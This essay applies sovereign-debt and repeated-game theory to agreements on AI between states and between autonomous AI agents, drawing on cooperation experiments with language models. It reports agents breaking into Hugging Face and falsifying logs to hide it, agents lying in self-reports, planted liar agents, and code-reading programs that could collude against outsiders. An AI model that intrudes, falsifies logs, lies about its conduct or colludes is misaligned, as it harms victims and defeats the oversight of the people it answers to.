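Agreements on AI depend as much as sovereign debt does on what a state can do after its breach is discovered. In Bulow and Rogoff's model, a country that defaults keeps its money. Similarly, a state that secretly trains a better AI model keeps the model, and no court can freeze it as it could a bank deposit. A state gains little from small-scale cheating on warhead limits. A limit on AI would be as stable only if a hidden lead mattered as little, or if the other state could soon catch up.

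Countries outside the agreement could also weaken it, as China's arsenal weakened New START. If a member loses 1 a month because it can't respond to an outsider, the longest tolerable lag falls from 13 months to 5, the same fall as when the temptation rises from 5 to 9.

Controls on chip exports can slow outsiders down, but they may also make an agreement with China harder to verify. The United States tightened its controls three days before the Shenzhen summit. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said that China had ordered few of the advanced Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy under license, because it is trying to develop its own supply. Foreign monitors can track American-designed chips through the export system, but they could track chips that China designs, makes and uses at home only if China let them into its factories.

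A state could use the planned incident channel to offer an excuse that nobody can check. Triolo expects that the channel would be used when, for example, an AI agent, a program that acts by itself, breaks into computers in the other country. Such break-ins have already happened between companies and across borders. VOA cites reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

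A government whose hackers had broken into a Chinese or American network could also blame an AI agent. Deliberate attacks would go unpunished if the victim always accepted this excuse, but if it never did, real accidents would set off retaliation, as weak demand sets off price wars in Green and Porter's model of a cartel. Lenders can audit a borrower who claims a bad year, but the victim of an attack can't rely on an agent's logs if the agent has falsified them.

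The two governments could avoid the question by agreeing on a fixed payment for every intrusion, whatever its cause, much as Rosendorff and Milner's escape clause attaches a penalty to breaking trade rules. The payment would have to exceed what a deliberate attack is worth to the attacker, and the victim would still have to trace the intrusion to its source.

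## Agreements between autonomous AI agents

An AI agent can hire another agent or buy data from it, and either may fail to deliver. Most agents in use today act for a person or company that the injured side can sue. But the law helps little when nobody can identify the owner or the sum is too small to sue over. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 66 million payments by agents, which came to $6.1 million, or about nine cents each. For payments that small, an agreement holds only if an agent would lose more by cheating than it would gain. This depends on whether others can recognize a cheater, learn what it did and refuse to deal with it, and on whether the cheater values future business.

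### A name that lasts

A state that defaults keeps its name and territory, but an AI agent's owner can often restart it under a new name. The new name frees the agent from its record, much as saving abroad lets the defaulter in Bulow and Rogoff's model do without its lenders. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice. In the model, a good record is worth protecting because it attracts business, but the extra business also gives the agent more to steal.

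Suppose an agent handles 100 a week for its customers, earns 5 in fees and could steal 80 at any time. With a weekly discount factor (δ) of 0.95, honest work is worth 100 in present value, so the agent stays honest if theft would end its business for good. If its owner can restart it and win back the same business after n weeks, it stays honest only if

100 ≥ 80 + 100 × 0.95ⁿ,

which requires n to be at least 32. A fixed charge for each new name would help, but a charge of 50 means little to an agent that can steal 8,000.

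Experiments in which every agent keeps its name cannot test this theory, but measurements from real markets suggest that a good record is easy to fake. Agent registries that follow a proposed standard, ERC-8004, have operated on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a study by Xiong and colleagues in which a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a score of 90, a plausible threshold for trust. An owner could supply that rating from a second agent. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

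Ramji and colleagues propose ratings that depend on a buyer's own network of trusted partners, so praise from strangers has little effect. In simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20 percent of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method based on similar buyers' choices.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a verified person, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner. This would also give the injured side someone to sue, which would bring back external enforcement. But according to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), researchers have not fully worked out how to verify the link between a user, the code and the responsibility for what the code does.

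### A future that matters

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when they have no future or no reputation to protect. Nine agents, all running on the same language model, met in pairs for 36 rounds. One agent in each pair, the donor, could pay 1 to give the other, the recipient, 5. The two then switched roles and moved on to new partners. No pair met twice, so a donor could benefit only through its reputation. In most versions, the recipient posted a public message about what the donor had done.

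A donor that refuses saves 1 but may lose 5 in the next round, so cooperation can sustain itself if δ is at least 1/5. The table shows how often three of the eight models donated.

| Conditions | DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | o4-mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known end, public messages, δ = 0.99 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Same, δ = 0.5 | 80% | 97% | 100% |
| Same, δ = 0.1 | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Known last round, public messages, δ = 0.99 | 0% | 2% | 96% |
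| No known end, no messages, δ = 0.99 | 0% | 0% | 36% |

The first two models, which reason at length before they answer, behave almost exactly as the theory of repeated games predicts. A known last round ends their cooperation, just as it ends lending in the simplest models of sovereign debt. GPT-4o mini usually donates even when it has nothing to gain. Its partners benefit, but the agreement is not self-enforcing, and a selfish partner could exploit GPT-4o mini.

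Zhu and colleagues instructed the agents to maximize their own long-run payoff and explained how to find an equilibrium, which may have led the agents to donate. But when the researchers removed the explanation, the two reasoning models still donated every time under the conditions in the first row.

Other experiments find cooperation that does not depend on future interaction. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1 percent of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent with changing ones. Among the language models, Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent, Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent, and Qwen always cooperated. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used the payoffs of the two-state game (5, 3, 1 and 0) for 15 rounds, let the players exchange messages and did not tell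 them when the game would end. Cooperation averaged between 89 and 95 percent through the last round. Patient, self-interested players might cooperate this way, but so would players that always cooperate.

In GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents share a fishery or another common resource, only a few models kept the resource from collapsing. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences.

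In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the instructions set the discount factor. A deployed agent's stake in the future depends on what its owner has told it to pursue and whether the owner will keep using it. If the theory developed for states also applies to AI agents, an agent hired for one task is in its last round from the start, and has a reason to behave well only if it is set up to protect its owner's later business.

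### Conduct that others can see

Public messages sustained cooperation in Zhu and colleagues' game even though agents could lie in them. To test how much the wording mattered, the researchers limited recipients to sending a 0 or a 1 with no agreed meaning, and Llama 4 Maverick's cooperation rate fell from 94 to 10 percent. When the 0 and 1 had an agreed meaning, agents could again cooperate at high rates, although several models still did worse than with full messages.

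The researchers also let donors report on themselves. Agents running on Qwen3-235B had donated 69 percent of the time, but now they never donated and told the truth in only 36 percent of rounds. The DeepSeek reasoning model still donated every time and never lied. In another test, the researchers planted two agents that never donated, praised each other and accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the liars, because they checked the accusations against their own experience.

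These agents always knew whether they had received the 5, an advantage that many real agents lack. A company that sells data to an agent may never learn that the agent passed a copy to someone else. An agent's own logs are weak evidence too, as the reports of falsified logs after the Hugging Face break-in suggest.

Agents can respond quickly to a visible breach. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) found that models detected and responded to a change in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds. Software agents may play those rounds in seconds, so they could detect a breach far faster than a government could.

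### Others who refuse a cheater

A donor who refuses to give to a known cheater saves 1 unit, so the punishment benefits the punisher, as Farrell and Maskin's solution requires. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never donated, the others gave it less and less as bad reports about it accumulated.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found reputation much less effective. It tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four games. In the repeated versions, each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another, and agents saw the results of the last three rounds. In the table, 0 percent is what the agents would earn if all defected, and 100 percent is what they would earn if all cooperated. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which owners gradually switch to whichever models earn most.

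| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain | After owners switch models |
|---|---|---|
| A single round | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners, with each partner's record | 32% | – |
| Same, with the records of its past partners too | 23% | – |
| A mediator that agents can let choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments | 80% | 100% |

When partners changed, the models cooperated less with an agent that had just cooperated than with a newcomer that had no record, so a good record brought little benefit. Longer records made the results worse, although they should have helped agents tell a cheater from an agent that had only refused to help a cheater. Agents would also need these records to punish those who deal with cheaters, as in Kletzer and Wright's model.

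Zhu and colleagues' agents may have done better because their messages explained what a partner had done, or because the recipient of a donation gained five times what the donor gave up. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the other player gains only twice what the cooperator gives up. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason.

Agents are less reliable when they have to pay to punish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round for 15 rounds. Whatever the agents put into a common pool grew by 60 percent, and the group shared it equally. Agents could join a group whose members could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. If all seven joined, an agent that contributed nothing instead of 20 would gain about 15 tokens. It would lose 18 if the other six each spent one token to punish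 it, so they could deter free-riding at little cost to each if all of them took part.

Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, about as much as people had in a similar experiment, and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. Both relied almost entirely on rewards, whereas people had punished more than they rewarded. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4. Another, o3-mini on its highest setting, contributed 12.6 and punished more, but its agents ended up with an average of 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

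Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation. However, their agents got new names every round, so none could build a reputation. Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models also stopped cooperating when they had no reputation to protect. The chance of immediate punishment could still have deterred free riders, but an agent that expects others to use their resources to punish them has little reason to use its own.

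*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish did not raise contributions among agents at any model size tested, although it does among people. Agents may also set penalties too low. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), defectors took over the population by the second iteration when the model chose the penalties, but high enough penalties led agents to cooperate.

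AI agents hesitate to exclude one another. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and could write rules as short programs, including rules that removed a member. They readily proposed removals that would have saved the group, then voted nearly all of them down. These removals were meant to survive a shortage rather than to punish a violation, so agents might be more willing to expel a cheater.

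### Deposits held by a program

An agent that nobody trusts can pay in advance, as Bulow and Rogoff's defaulter does when it buys insurance. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes how a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, can hold the money and release it once preset conditions are met. Neither side can withdraw the money before then. This is a form of external enforcement in which the program and the computers that run it replace a court.

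A deposit reduces the need for a lasting identity. If the agent that could steal 80 would lose a deposit of 50, a restart would have to set it back only 7 weeks of business, instead of 32, to deter theft. A deposit of 75 would make theft pointless even if the owner could restart the agent the following week. Both figures assume the deposit earns a fair return. If it doesn't, Gatta and colleagues point out, tying up money makes honest work less profitable.

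The contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested resemble programmed deposits, because the game carried out the payments. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If the contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the partner with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, even in a single round. The agents wrote and voted on such contracts themselves. This may be harder when their positions differ, since *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) finds that agents bargain poorly in unequal situations.

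*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a stricter design. In its example, an agent arranging a trip may spend up to 2,000, may book only hotels rated 7 or higher and must obtain a visa. A small program carries out each step only after the agent proves that the step obeys the terms. The program releases the payment when the agent proves that it has met the goal, or returns the money if the deadline passes first. These limits hold even if the owner replaces the agent or someone hijacks it.

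The program can check only the records it receives. It can confirm that a hotel's listed rating is 7, but not that the hotel earned the rating or that the room is clean. Another standard, ERC-8183, relies on an evaluator to decide whether an agent has done its work. The parties have to trust the evaluator, much as holders of Argentina's GDP warrants had to trust the government's statistics. A deposit also deters a breach only if the agent would lose more than it would gain.

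### Agents that read each other's code

Two programs can exchange their source code before they act, whereas governments cannot read each other's intentions. The simplest useful program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both sides submit it in the two-state game, each gets 3. A side that submits anything else gets at most 1, because its opponent's program detects the difference and defects. Each program can respond to a breach before it happens, so cooperation holds even in a single round, whatever the discount factor. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by submitting different code.

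Requiring identical code is fragile, because a harmless difference in spelling would end cooperation. A more flexible program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies eight short programs, some based on such proofs, and uses proof-checking software to establish the outcome for every pair. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that analyzed an opponent's code and adapted to it, so models can use the method at least in simple games.

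Such cooperation can hurt outsiders. For example, two sellers' programs could use it to keep prices high. Tewolde and colleagues warn that methods for helping agents cooperate may also help them collude.

A deployed agent is harder to read than these programs. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers inside a language model, and nobody can yet prove from them what it will do. Its code also doesn't reveal facts about the outside world, such as whether the data it sells is genuine. The owner can also change the agent after the other side has read it. Security hardware can certify which code is running at a given moment, and ERC-8004 provides a place to record such certificates, but neither stops the owner from installing a new version later. Reading the code is therefore most useful when the program is short and the owner can't change it once it holds the money.
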